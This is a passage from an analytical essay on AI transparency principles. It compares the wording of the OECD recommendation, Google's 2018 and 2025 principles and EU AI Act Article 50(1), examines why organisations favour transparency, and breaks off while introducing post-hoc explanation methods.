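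The main reply is that context can make a broad word specific. Mei and colleagues accept part of this, since they say that a broad term can unite researchers from different fields behind a general aim. Basl, Sandler and Tiell (2021), in *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, develop the reply more fully with an example from medicine. Respect for patients is at least as vague as transparency, but medical ethicists interpreted it as respect for patients' own choices and derived from that a requirement of informed consent. They then specified that the patient must receive the relevant information, understand it and decide without undue pressure.

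Ethics committees and professional bodies turned these conditions into practices, such as giving people information in their first language. The practices differ between emergency medicine and ordinary clinics, and they are still changing after decades of use. Basl and colleagues think AI principles need to be turned into practices in the same way, and that otherwise they are little more than platitudes.

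The same method would work for Dana's loan. If the aim is to let her contest a mistaken refusal, she needs to know that a score decided her application, what information the company used, what would have changed the result and whom to contact. A copy of the model's code would add little. If the aim is to prevent discrimination, a regulator needs results for different groups of applicants, and giving auditors access matters more than sending Dana a letter.

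Smith and colleagues' survey offers some support for this reply. The respondents were 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy. All three groups placed accuracy and privacy protection first among the things that matter when using AI. The information they wanted depended on the situation. When ordinary users chose the three most useful features, 12% included a statement of what the system should not be used for if the task was low-stakes, compared with 44% if it was a health question.

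The survey is weaker evidence that people mean the same thing by transparency. Respondents chose their priorities from a fixed list, which may have made their views look more alike than they are. They also rated all 13 features in the survey as important, with no group's average below 3.97 out of 5. Wanting every form of transparency doesn't settle which one an organisation owes them.

Mei and colleagues and Basl and colleagues agree that the word is not enough by itself. Medicine, unlike most AI principles, has institutions whose job is to decide what consent requires. Courts can similarly decide what a law requires. Mei and colleagues cite "meaningful information", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as an example of vague language whose meaning lawyers and engineers had to guess. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the phrase more specific in the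 Austrian credit case, almost seven years after the GDPR took effect. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the court held that people may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. No court has the same task for a voluntary principle, so its meaning usually depends on what the issuing organisation chooses to specify.

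## How the wording of a transparency promise weakens it

Most transparency promises are only a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording determine how much anyone can demand from the organisation that made them. It is hard to sort such sentences into clear and vague ones by impression. Sebastião and Dias planned to label the transparency in their four texts "clear" or "fuzzy", but dropped the labels, partly because they were too subjective to apply consistently. Narrower questions are easier to answer from the words of a clause:

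1. Who must act? If a clause addresses a whole industry, each company can leave the work to another.
2. Is the verb a duty or an aspiration? An organisation that "must" or "will" do something has promised more than one that "should" or "aims to".
3. What exactly must the organisation make known? "Information about the system" could be a test report or an advertisement.
4. To whom? A company can inform a regulator without informing the people its system affects.
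5. When? An organisation without a deadline is never late.
6. What qualifiers and exceptions apply, and who decides whether they do?
7. What happens if the organisation does nothing?

A reader who can answer all seven questions from the text should be able to recognise a breach. Each question the text leaves unanswered lets the organisation do less than it seems to promise.

### The OECD principle

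Few transparency clauses have as much official support as the OECD's. In the current text, the OECD begins by recommending that "AI Actors should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". They should give people information that is "meaningful", "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art", for four purposes:

- to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do
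- to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work
- "where feasible and useful", to help people understand an output that affects them, by giving them plain information on what led to it
- to enable people whom an output harms to challenge it

Suppose Dana's bank, which refused her a car loan because of an automated score, adopts this text as its policy. "AI Actors" would cover both the bank and the company that produced the score, and the text does not divide the work between them. The bank could expect the scoring company to explain her score of 570 points, and the scoring company could expect the bank to do it because Dana is the bank's customer.

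"Should commit to" is weak because "should" only makes a recommendation, and the recommendation is only to make a commitment. The bank could satisfy the opening sentence by announcing that it is committed to transparency. The next sentence is stronger because it concerns providing information.

"Meaningful" describes the quality of that information but doesn't specify who judges it. The bank might think it meaningful to tell Dana that her score was too low, although she wouldn't learn about the unpaid phone bill that the scoring company had wrongly recorded against her. The Court of Justice has interpreted the same word in the GDPR, but a bank that adopts the OECD's text decides for itself what counts as meaningful.

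"Appropriate to the context" lets the bank decide how important an interaction is. The OECD explains in its commentary that disclosure should be proportionate to the importance of the interaction, which is sensible for a spam filter. But a €10,000 loan may be major for Dana and routine for a bank that handles thousands. The OECD adds that the growing number of AI applications may affect whether disclosure is desirable or feasible in some cases. A bank could therefore cite its own growing use of AI as a reason to tell people less.

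The phrase "consistent with the state of art" may raise the standard as better methods of explanation appear, or it may excuse a company whose model nobody can yet explain.

"Where feasible and useful" weakens the promise most in Dana's case, because it applies to explanations of particular results, which would have helped her most. The bank has to explain a result only if it finds an explanation both feasible and useful. "Feasible" could mean technically possible or affordable, and "useful" could mean useful to Dana or to customers in general. The bank also does not have to tell her that it is relying on this condition, so if she hears nothing, she cannot tell whether it judged an explanation useless or ignored its policy.

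Even a bank that does explain can choose what to include. The OECD lists the sources of data, factors, processes "and/or" logic behind a result. Read literally, this would let the bank name only a source, such as "records from a credit agency", though that would hardly serve the stated aim of helping people understand the output. Under the commentary, organisations "may consider" providing more helpful information, such as the main factors in a decision or the reason a similar case ended differently.

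The text is firmer on telling people they are dealing with AI and on enabling them to challenge a harmful result. Neither commitment is limited by "where feasible and useful", although the general qualifiers still apply. If the bank's letter gave Dana nothing she could dispute, she could fairly argue that the bank had failed to meet the purpose of its own policy, but she would have difficulty finding someone with the authority to rule in her favor.

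The clause contains no deadline and no consequence for an organisation that ignores it. The OECD does follow up with reviews, one of which (OECD, 2024) assessed the recommendation's implementation and continued relevance. Such a review may embarrass a government, but it is unlikely to examine a bank's letter to an applicant. Because the text comes from an official body, it can still look stronger than it is. Sebastião and Dias describe the recommendation and the EU's AI Act as "binding documents", although only the AI Act is binding.

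### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

Google published seven AI principles in 2018 and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. None of the seven is titled "Transparency", and the word appears only once, in the principle on privacy, where Google promises to "provide appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". Under a different principle, "Be accountable to people", Google promises to design systems that offer "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal".

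Google's promises are stronger than the OECD's in some respects, because Google names itself as the party that will act and "will design" is firmer than "should commit". The rest of the wording is looser. The grammar leaves it unclear whether people will receive explanations or only opportunities for them, and Google does not specify what it will explain, how soon, or who would decide an appeal.

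Suppose an automated system removed a shop from Google Maps, and the owner received a message saying the listing had broken the rules, with a link to a complaint form. The message is a kind of explanation, and the form is a kind of appeal. The owner might find both useless but could not show that Google had broken its promise, because Google decides what is "relevant" and "appropriate". The word "appropriate" appears three times in Google's principles on accountability and privacy. Tencent's framework gives companies the same discretion by having them explain "when appropriate".

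On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the list with its revised *AI Principles*, whose three principles cover bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The text no longer includes the words "transparency", "explanations", "appeal", "notice", "consent" or "accountable". The closest remaining clause is about "implementing appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Human "direction and control" has become human "oversight", and "opportunities for feedback" have become "feedback mechanisms". Nothing has replaced the explanations or the appeal, and feedback mechanisms let users inform Google without giving them an explanation.

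Google also wrote most of its 2018 promises with "we will". In the revision, it says what its approach "means" in phrases that begin with words such as "implementing", "investing" and "promoting". These read more like descriptions of what the company already does, so it is harder to identify anything Google has promised to do.

Google's old AI principles ruled out some uses of AI in weapons and surveillance. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected to the new principles because it feared their vague language would allow these uses.

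Google's revised principles no longer promise users an explanation. This does not show that Google now explains less to them, because its products can include notices that no principle mentions, some of which the law requires. *Our AI Principles*, the web version of the revised text, also has a paragraph on governance that mentions advice from outside experts, safety tests and "robust provenance solutions", which are ways of tracing where content came from.

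### A binding clause for comparison

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, providers "shall ensure" that people who interact directly with an AI system learn that it is one (European Commission, *Article 50*, online edition as amended to July 2026). A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Article 50(5) requires that people have this information by their first interaction with the system.

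Providers do not have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty also does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public can use them to report a crime. The police could therefore use AI undercover without disclosing it, but people who report a crime through a chatbot on a police website must be told that it is AI.

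"Obvious" is about as vague as "appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge whether it applies, but that judgment is not final. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) and expects providers to demonstrate that it applies. Providers must consider everyone likely to encounter the system, including children and older people. They can use the exception only if an average member of that audience would have almost no doubt that the system is AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers meets this standard, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might take for a person's does not.

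In its guidelines, the European Commission also describes notices that are insufficient on their own, such as a line in the terms and conditions, a vague label like "assistant" or the general statement "Services on this website use AI". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but a customer or regulator can still compare a company's notice with them.

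Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems that were already on the market. An amendment gave the providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate requirement to mark AI-generated content, but no extra time to comply with Article 50(1). Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, which can also act on their own initiative.

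The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The clause can be this precise partly because it requires providers to reveal so little. If a chatbot took Dana's loan application, its provider would have to make sure she was told it was an AI. The duty does not cover the model that scores her application, because she does not interact with it. Other parts of the AI Act deal with systems used in decisions about people.

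| Question | OECD | Google, 2018 | Google, 2025 | Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "AI Actors" in general | Google | Google | The system's provider |
| Duty or aspiration? | "Should commit", "should provide" | "Will design", "will give" | Description of practice ("implementing") | "Shall ensure" |
| What must they make known? | What AI can do, when it is in use, what led to an output and what people need to challenge it | "Relevant explanations" and the use of data | Nothing specific to users | That the person is interacting with an AI system |
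| To whom? | Stakeholders and people affected | "People" | Not stated | People who interact with the system |
| When? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | By the first interaction |
| What qualifiers and exceptions apply? | "Meaningful", "appropriate to the context", "where feasible and useful" | "Appropriate", "relevant" | "Appropriate", applied to human oversight | Obvious cases and some law enforcement systems |
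| What happens if they do nothing? | No consequence for organisations | Not stated | Not stated | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Each of these texts contains words whose meaning people could dispute. Only under Article 50(1) can someone other than the organisation settle the dispute.

### The case for flexible wording

Vague wording has good reasons behind it. The OECD's principle has to cover spam filters, credit scores and medical diagnosis, and a list of disclosures detailed enough for a credit score would be excessive for a spam filter. Basl and colleagues argue that no general standard of transparency can fit every AI system.

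General wording also stays applicable for longer. The AI Act entered into force in 2024. Because Article 50(1) covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people, the Commission could apply it two years later to AI agents, which make bookings or conclude contracts on someone's behalf. The Commission's guidelines add that agents must disclose whom they are acting for, which the clause does not mention.

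Full disclosure can also cause harm. If the scoring company told Dana whose phone bill it had found, it would reveal another person's debts. If a bank published the exact signs it uses to detect fraud, criminals could avoid them. The OECD warns that requiring explainability may make some systems less accurate, because designers may have to limit the variables to a number people can follow. It also warns that the costs could put small companies at a disproportionate disadvantage. Source code and datasets may be trade secrets, and they may be too technical to help anyone understand a result.

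Governments that would reject a detailed rule may be able to agree on looser wording. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, explains that the OECD principles are non-binding so that governments can adapt them to their own laws. But the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that the organisation preferred words such as "fairness" and "transparency" to the vaguer "ethics", because ethics is tied to values that vary between cultures. This does not prove that governments would have rejected a more exact clause, but they probably find it easier to agree that people should understand AI decisions than on who should pay for the explanations.

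Protecting trade secrets and keeping models accurate are good reasons to leave the content and form of the information open, but weaker reasons for omitting who must act, by when, and who decides whether an exception applies. Naming the responsible company reveals no trade secret, and setting a deadline does not make a model less accurate. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers can choose any suitable way of informing people that they are interacting with an AI system, but they must do so no later than the first interaction.

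Binding law also contains qualifiers like the OECD's "where feasible and useful". Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content with reliable methods "as far as this is technically feasible". But a provider that relies on those words may have to justify its decision to a regulator, while an organisation following the OECD principle can decide for itself what is feasible and useful.

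The comparison is somewhat unfair to the OECD, which cannot fine companies. It is also much easier to say that a chatbot is a machine than to explain a credit decision. But the OECD could have recommended that organisations give reasons whenever they withhold an explanation, without prescribing what any explanation should contain.

### From a commitment to specific content

Basl and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which they call "justified opacity", in their 2021 paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. An organisation may have good reason to use a system that nobody can explain, but it should be open about that reason. For example, patients might accept a diagnostic tool that their doctors cannot interpret if it is significantly more accurate than the alternatives. Under such a commitment, Dana's bank could not treat its silence as proof that an explanation would have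 been useless.

Basl and colleagues propose turning general commitments into specific ones, with informed consent in medicine as the model. An organisation that uses AI would first ask why transparency matters in the case at hand. The possible reasons they discuss include fair treatment, compliance with the law, trust and people's control over their own lives. It would then decide whom it owes transparency and which form would serve the purpose.

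The right kind of transparency depends on its purpose. Basl and colleagues note that making a system more interpretable might reduce concerns about safety but would do little to increase trust. To make a transparency promise specific, an organisation would also state how it will measure whether it has kept the promise, and would keep revising the details.

The comparison with medicine is limited because patients consent before a treatment and can refuse it, whereas Dana might hear about the score only after the bank had used it. She could not easily refuse to be scored if every bank used such scores.

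Medicine also has bodies outside the individual clinic that help set the standards for consent. For AI, Basl and colleagues recommend mostly internal measures, such as ethics committees, responsible innovation officers and staff training, although they also suggest audits and consultation with affected communities. A company could follow their advice, write an exact commitment and remain the only judge of whether it had kept it. The main penalty they mention is damage to a company's reputation when policymakers, employees and customers see that it has not lived up to its statements.

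### A clause that a bank could break

The OECD's recommendation to explain results "where feasible and useful" shows how much a rewrite has to add. The following version applies only to consumer lending, and its numbers are illustrative:

> A lender that refuses a personal loan wholly or partly because of an automated score must tell the applicant so in the refusal letter. There it must also state the applicant's score, the score it required, the company that produced the score and the four recorded facts that lowered it most. The lender must also name an employee who has the power to change the decision. If the applicant disputes a fact, that employee must reply with reasons within 14 days. The lender may withhold a fact only to protect another person's data or to prevent fraud, and must tell the applicant which ground it is using. An applicant may complain of any breach to the financial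 ombudsman, who may inspect the lender's records and order it to decide the application again.

The ombudsman is an outside official who settles disputes between banks and their customers. A bank could adopt the clause by agreeing in advance to accept the ombudsman's orders, and a legislature could impose it on all lenders.

The rewrite keeps some of the flexibility the OECD wanted. The lender can still use any kind of model, keep its code private and protect other people's data. But the rewrite applies less widely than the OECD's wording, since a hospital or an employer would need a different clause. It might also discourage some lenders from using models whose results they cannot break down into separate facts.

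Some breaches would still be hard to detect. Dana might not notice if the letter listed the wrong facts, and whether a lender can reliably identify the right ones depends on the model and the method of explanation. A letter to one applicant also would not show that the model underrates part-time workers as a group.

The bank's letter told the applicant only that the bank could not offer her the loan. Under the OECD's wording, the bank could reply that it had not considered an explanation useful. The rewritten clause would let her recognise the most likely breach as soon as she read the letter. She could then send the letter to the ombudsman and point out that it contained neither a score nor a reason.

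## Why so many organisations choose transparency

Loose wording makes a principle easier to adopt, but it does not explain why organisations choose transparency over other principles. Dignity is at least as vague, yet in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin and colleagues found it in only 13 of 84 documents, compared with 73 for transparency. Transparency's popularity has six main explanations: AI systems are opaque, people with different values can all accept transparency, the ideal is older than AI, engineers can work on it, organisations give up less by adopting it than by accepting limits on their conduct, and organisations copy one another's documents.

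Schiff and colleagues asked more broadly why organisations publish these documents. Based on 112 documents, they propose six motives in three pairs. An organisation's goal may be to benefit society or to gain an economic or political advantage. Strategically, it may use the document to plan its own work, as Qatar did with its national AI strategy, or to influence others, including lawmakers. For its reputation, it may want to look responsible or like a leader in AI.

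One document can serve several of these motives, and a company that wants to look responsible may also be responsible. SAP wrote that it aimed "to help the world run better and improve people's lives". Schiff and colleagues find documents like SAP's hard to explain without some concern for society, although a company with no such concern could have written the same sentence. They add that departments of a large organisation may have conflicting goals and that the people who develop a document may not be clear about their own motives. Stated intentions are therefore weaker evidence than how often different issuers mention transparency, what reasons they give and which forms they accept.

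### AI systems really are opaque

Organisations may endorse transparency because AI is opaque to the people it affects. If so, we would expect their documents to justify transparency mainly by the harm that opacity causes. We would also expect organisations of every kind to endorse it, since regulators, customers and AI companies' own engineers all struggle to understand these systems.

Both predictions hold fairly well. Jobin and colleagues found that documents present transparency primarily as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) scored the same 112 documents on 25 topics, giving each topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if minor and 2 if substantive. Transparency was among the five topics with the highest average scores, and public bodies, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) all treated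 those five as important.

But not every real problem gets this much attention. AI systems consume energy and depend on low-profile human work, such as labelling data and moderating content. Hagendorff found that only one of 21 documents discussed these issues.

The opacity of AI also explains why organisations endorse transparency in general better than it explains the specific promises they make. If they had mainly wanted to help people like Dana, whose bank refused her a loan without mentioning the automated score, more of them would probably have called for telling people about such decisions. Only seven of the 36 documents that Fjeld and colleagues reviewed did so.

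### People with different values can all accept it

In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) argue that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself. For example, an operating system that notifies its user of a new email discloses information without any ethical consequence. They call transparency a "pro-ethical condition" because it matters ethically when the information disclosed helps or harms some other principle.

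They describe two ways transparency can support other principles. Some principles, including accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent, depend on information. In 2001, for example, Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to burst, and drivers could not have protected themselves without knowing about the defect. Other principles, such as privacy and copyright, limit the flow of information, and transparency supports them by telling people what the limits are, as when a consent form states who may see a patient's data.

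Disclosure can also damage the same principles. Easier access to medical records may help life-saving research but also expose patients to fraud. False or partial information can be worse than none, as it was for investors who relied on the published accounts of the energy company Enron. Turilli and Floridi conclude that organisations have to decide case by case what to disclose.

On this account, transparency is a means to ends such as safety and privacy, although documents list it alongside them. This could help explain its popularity. A company concerned about safety, a regulator concerned about privacy and a trade union concerned about working conditions all need information, so each can endorse transparency without accepting the others' priorities.

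The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements like this "incompletely theorized". His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result but not on the fundamental principle behind it. Two judges might both rule that a landlord cannot evict a tenant, one because of the contract and the other because the tenant has nowhere to go.

Sunstein's 1995 account emphasises agreement on particular outcomes, whereas transparency is an abstraction. His later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), covers agreement on both abstractions and particulars. People who disagree about what is right can still adopt a constitution if they agree on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". To live under it, they later need to agree on particular doctrines and practices. AI principles documents mostly contain abstract agreements,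 which leave individual cases open.

If this explains transparency's popularity, organisations should give different reasons for the principle and disagree once someone makes it specific. Their reasons do differ. Jobin and colleagues cite twelve documents that connect transparency with trust, ten that connect it with reducing harm or improving AI, six that give legal reasons and six that mention democracy, participation or dialogue. Only three documents are in both of the first two groups. These citations may be examples rather than complete counts, but they suggest that organisations adopted the same principle because of different concerns. Some documents also recommend transparency as a way to achieve justice, which fits Turilli and Floridi's view that it is a means to other ends.

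Organisations can say they support transparency while disagreeing about the specifics. Some call for disclosure of source code, but the trade association ITI wants governments to avoid requiring it.

Transparency may be common because it is useful to people with very different aims and general enough that supporting it does not commit them to a particular measure. Neither quality is enough on its own to make a principle common. Protecting whistleblowers also helps people hold organisations to account, but Hagendorff found it in only two of 21 documents. Dignity is abstract, but few documents include it.

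### The ideal is older than AI

Many of the organisations that wrote AI principles already had transparency rules for other matters. *Types of Platform Transparency* (Leone de Castris, 2022) traces transparency as a political ideal to the Enlightenment. In the 1790s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that secrecy was an instrument of conspiracy and should never be the normal system of government. Legislators turned the ideal into law in the 20th century, for example in the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 and Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976.

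Transparency rules for companies developed separately, to protect people who had less information than the businesses they dealt with. After the stock market crash of 1929, the United States introduced disclosure rules and created the Securities and Exchange Commission. From the 1960s, activists also demanded information about pollution, corruption and working conditions. Many companies responded with voluntary reports and codes of conduct, and Leone de Castris notes that this let them manage how much the public could see. The AI principles documents of the 2010s resemble these voluntary codes more than they resemble the laws.

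The usual source for the ideal is a sentence that the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in *Other People's Money* (1913): "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants." *The Mixed Blessings of Financial Transparency* calls the remark a slogan that countless advocates have used to present openness as self-evidently good. It quotes the sentence without "said to be", which makes Brandeis sound more certain than he was.

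Brandeis's proposal was much more specific than the slogan. He was writing about investment bankers, who charged large commissions on the bonds and shares they sold. J. P. Morgan & Co. had received $5.1 million from a single railway bond issue, mainly for arranging for others to take on the risk of selling the bonds. Brandeis wanted the law to require bankers to state their commissions in large type in every letter and advertisement that invited people to invest. He expected investors who saw an excessive charge to refuse to buy, which would force the bankers to lower it.

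Brandeis also anticipated how such a rule could fail. He thought that filing the figures with a public official would not be enough, because investors would not see them, and that investors should not be able to waive the requirement. He believed an earlier British law had largely failed, partly because it required only filing and allowed waivers. His proposal therefore specified who had to disclose what, to whom and when, details that most AI principles documents leave open.

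If AI principles grew out of these traditions, people who already worked with transparency rules should be prominent among the authors, and the documents should apply transparency to familiar subjects. There is evidence of both. Five of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied came from data protection authorities or their international conference. The main subjects of transparency in the documents include the use of data, the purpose of that use and automated decisions, all of which data protection law already covered. *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (ITI, 2022) makes the connection directly by supporting a right, similar to the one in privacy laws, to question AI decisions.

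Freedom of information laws were already decades old when transparency rose to first place in Corrêa and colleagues' collection in 2018, so old traditions alone cannot explain the sudden change. The GDPR took effect that year and may have encouraged organisations to apply an existing idea to AI. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal also broke in 2018, so the timing fits a response to a new problem equally well.

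### Engineers can work on it

Hagendorff notes that the most common principles are those for which "technical fixes can be or have already been developed". Computer scientists have built methods to explain a model's outputs, measure bias and protect personal data, and several technology companies offer tools for reducing bias. He argues that values such as transparency, fairness and privacy are the easiest to express mathematically. Organisations may prefer them because they seem to make an ethical problem an engineering one.

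He connects this preference with who writes the documents. Women made up 37.1% of the named authors, and he argues that the documents reflect a typically male way of reasoning about ethics, which treats AI systems as isolated objects for experts to improve. By contrast, he says, the reports of the AI Now Institute, a research centre led mainly by women, place AI within wider social and ecological relationships. But his own table shows that all three AI Now reports discuss transparency, which counts against extending this argument to it.

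Technical appeal may help explain why some companies like transparency, but it doesn't explain well why so many other issuers wanted outside examiners or simply more disclosure. If technical appeal made transparency popular, we would expect issuers to propose technical ways of achieving it, especially companies that could build them. Companies did make most of the technical proposals that Jobin and colleagues found. But Jobin and colleagues cite only six documents for technical solutions, compared with ten for audits, which data protection offices and non-profit organisations preferred.

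Schiff and colleagues also found a mixed picture. Companies tend to emphasise issues that seem to have technical fixes, including bias and transparency, but only relative to the other topics they cover. They generally did not score higher than other issuers in absolute terms. Company documents cover 12 of the 25 topics on average, compared with 16.6 in public documents, so transparency stands out more in the shorter list. Companies may also focus on transparency because it concerns their customers, and because they regard unemployment, which public bodies emphasise, as a matter for governments.

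Explainability provides a more direct test, because it depends more on technical research than a notice or a published policy does. In Rudschies and colleagues' sample, companies mentioned it much less often than public bodies did, and Schiff and colleagues found that NGOs emphasise it more than companies do. Both findings contradict the expectation that its technical nature would make companies especially keen on it.

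It is also hard to find a counterexample to Hagendorff's explanation, because it includes principles that could have a technical fix in the future. Engineers can measure and reduce the energy that AI uses, yet only one document discussed AI's hidden costs, which include energy. The influence may also run the other way, with researchers building tools for explanation and fairness because organisations were already asking for them.

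### It costs less than limits on conduct

Companies may favour transparency because it costs them little. A company that promises it can usually keep selling the same product, while a ban or a compulsory safety test could delay the product or remove it from the market. Companies may also hope that promising transparency will persuade legislators not to impose stricter rules. Hagendorff argues that ethics guidelines in general suggest to legislators that self-governance is sufficient. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute has made a similar charge about transparency in particular, calling the practice "transparency washing".

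ITI's 2022 paper shows what one industry group wanted while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. ITI supported telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also supported giving people clear information about decisions that harm their fundamental rights, and a way to challenge them. But it asked legislators to limit the requirements in several ways:

- They should apply to specific high-risk uses, not to algorithms in general.
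- They should apply after a system is in use, not before.
- They should not force companies to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property.
- They should be flexible about what a disclosure contains.
- Only the organisation that deploys a system should have to make the disclosure, not the developer.

ITI defends these limits by arguing that publishing source code could help attackers and expose trade secrets. It also points out that the developer of a general-purpose system cannot anticipate every use. Under the last condition, however, Dana's bank would have to tell her about the score, while the company that built the scoring model would only have to avoid sales terms that forbid the bank to tell her.

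The paper is good evidence that ITI accepted the less burdensome forms of transparency and resisted the more burdensome ones. It is much weaker evidence that the group hoped to avoid limits on conduct, because it discusses how to design transparency requirements and does not offer them in exchange for anything. It also shows that some forms of transparency are burdensome, since ITI would otherwise have had little reason to ask for limits on the requirements.

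In *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft called for letting AI mature before regulating it, and predicted that rules would take more than a couple of years but almost certainly less than two decades. Schiff and colleagues cite this call as an example of how a company might try to influence the law, but add that it could do so out of genuine concern for society. The passage is evidence that Microsoft wanted legislators to wait, but not that the company offered transparency as the alternative.

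Disclosure can also benefit a company's reputation. *Transparency* (Flyverbom, 2016) discusses the reports in which Google publishes governments' requests to remove information. These reports contain important facts and respond to real public concern, but they also direct attention to governments and away from Google's own role. According to Flyverbom, Google began to discuss the reports' limits only after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Flyverbom argues that an organisation that discloses information always chooses what to leave out, so disclosure can be a way of managing what the public sees.

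Low cost to companies does not seem to be the main reason for transparency's popularity. If it were, companies should endorse transparency more than other issuers do, but in the largest review governments mention it more often than companies do. In Hagendorff's smaller sample, all four documents with government backing discuss transparency, compared with four of the eight he classes as industry documents, and two of those four are guides from the IEEE, a professional body. The industry documents that don't discuss it include Google's principles and those of the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and others. Groups that campaign for stricter rules also ask for transparency, and a wish to prevent such rules would not explain their support.

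Governments might also benefit from a commitment that requires little of them. Many want to attract AI companies, and a general principle lets them show concern without discouraging investment. Schiff and colleagues found that public-sector documents emphasised economic growth more than those of companies or NGOs. Some governments were also open about wanting to look like leaders. Mexico's document described the country as the first in Latin America to join an "elite club" of nations with an AI strategy, and Qatar wanted others to see it as a role model.

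Yet more than half of the documents from public bodies discuss how at least one law applies to AI ethics, compared with about one in five company documents. According to Schiff and colleagues, public bodies often wrote their documents to prepare for later regulation. This fits poorly with the idea that governments chose transparency to avoid regulating, even though few of their documents proposed binding rules. The explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute, because if support for transparency shows self-interest whether it comes from a company or a government, no pattern of support could count against the explanation.

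A preference for disclosure over limits on conduct does not prove that someone wants to protect an industry. Brandeis was one of the bankers' strongest critics, yet he thought the law should not generally fix their profits and preferred to reduce them through compulsory disclosure.

If companies promise transparency because it places little burden on them, that would explain why they prefer general wording, accept notices and resist publishing code. It does not explain why governments, researchers and campaigners promote the same principle.

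### Documents copy one another

An organisation writing its first AI principles would naturally look at existing ones. If organisations copied extensively, later documents should cite earlier ones and repeat their lists, and a principle that was common early on should stay common even when the organisations adopting it have no particular interest in it.

Some authors consulted earlier documents. Schiff and colleagues found that the governments of Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Tunisia all referred to other governments' documents and presented their own as a way to join an established group. Several public documents also cited frameworks from NGOs. Hagendorff left out a book on ethical guidelines, funded by the Future of Life Institute, because it only repeated the institute's principles.

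A citation shows that the authors knew of an earlier document, but they might have included transparency anyway. Documents from five governments are also a small part of the 54 public documents in the collection. When governments adopt a common text, as they did with the OECD's recommendation, the similarity is deliberate and may reflect real agreement.

It is harder to explain by simple copying why transparency replaced accountability as the leading principle in 2018. Authors who copied the existing lists would have kept accountability first. They may instead have copied a few prominent documents that emphasised transparency, but that would not explain why anyone chose it for those documents.

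### How to tell the explanations apart

The best-supported account combines three of these explanations. AI's opacity gave organisations a reason to discuss transparency, earlier laws gave them a familiar way to discuss it, and the idea was general and useful enough for people with different values to accept. Low cost probably influenced what companies promised, and copying probably made the documents more alike, though nobody knows by how much. Technical appeal has the weakest support as a general explanation.

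These explanations are compatible, and most of them would make transparency common, so another count of documents would do little to show which matter most. More specific comparisons could help, such as one between countries with and without data protection laws. AI systems are no easier to understand in countries without these laws, so if issuers there mentioned transparency much less often, that would suggest that legal tradition matters more than the opacity of AI systems. Researchers would have to allow for differences in wealth and in how widely people use AI.

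Cost and technical appeal predict different promises from companies. Telling users that a chatbot is a machine is cheap and takes little engineering, so companies trying to save money should promise such notices. Reliably explaining a large model's decision is a technical challenge and may be expensive, so companies attracted by technical problems should promise explanations. Few of the 12 company documents in the sample mention explainability, which points to cost, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

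Researchers could measure copying by arranging the documents by date and searching later ones for distinctive phrases from earlier ones. They could then check whether transparency is less common in documents with little borrowed text.

To study whether companies use transparency to avoid stricter rules, researchers could compare how the same company lobbied on a bill that required disclosure and on one that limited its conduct. California's recent AI bills make this comparison possible. A company that supported the first bill and opposed the second might still have objected to something in the second other than the limits on its conduct. Early drafts and internal messages would show more about its reasons. Freedom of information laws may give researchers access to such records from governments, but they generally do not cover private companies.

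## What a promise of explainability can deliver

Explainability is the hardest part of a transparency promise to keep, because even an organisation that wants to explain a result may be unable to find out why its system produced it. The value of a promise of explainability depends largely on the kind of model used.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

If the company that scored Dana's loan application used a short table of points, its staff could read from it how many points she lost for the unpaid phone bill and part-time work. The table would be both the model and the explanation, so the two could not differ.

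If the company used a large neural network, its staff would need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account that a separate method produces after the decision. These methods work by changing the information that goes into a model and recording how the result changes. Some of the best known are:

- **LIME**, which makes many small changes to one person's details and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The formula approximates the model only for people similar to that person.
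- **SHAP**, which compares a person's score with the scores of other people and divides the difference among the facts about that person.
- **Counterfactual explanations**, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had worked full-time".

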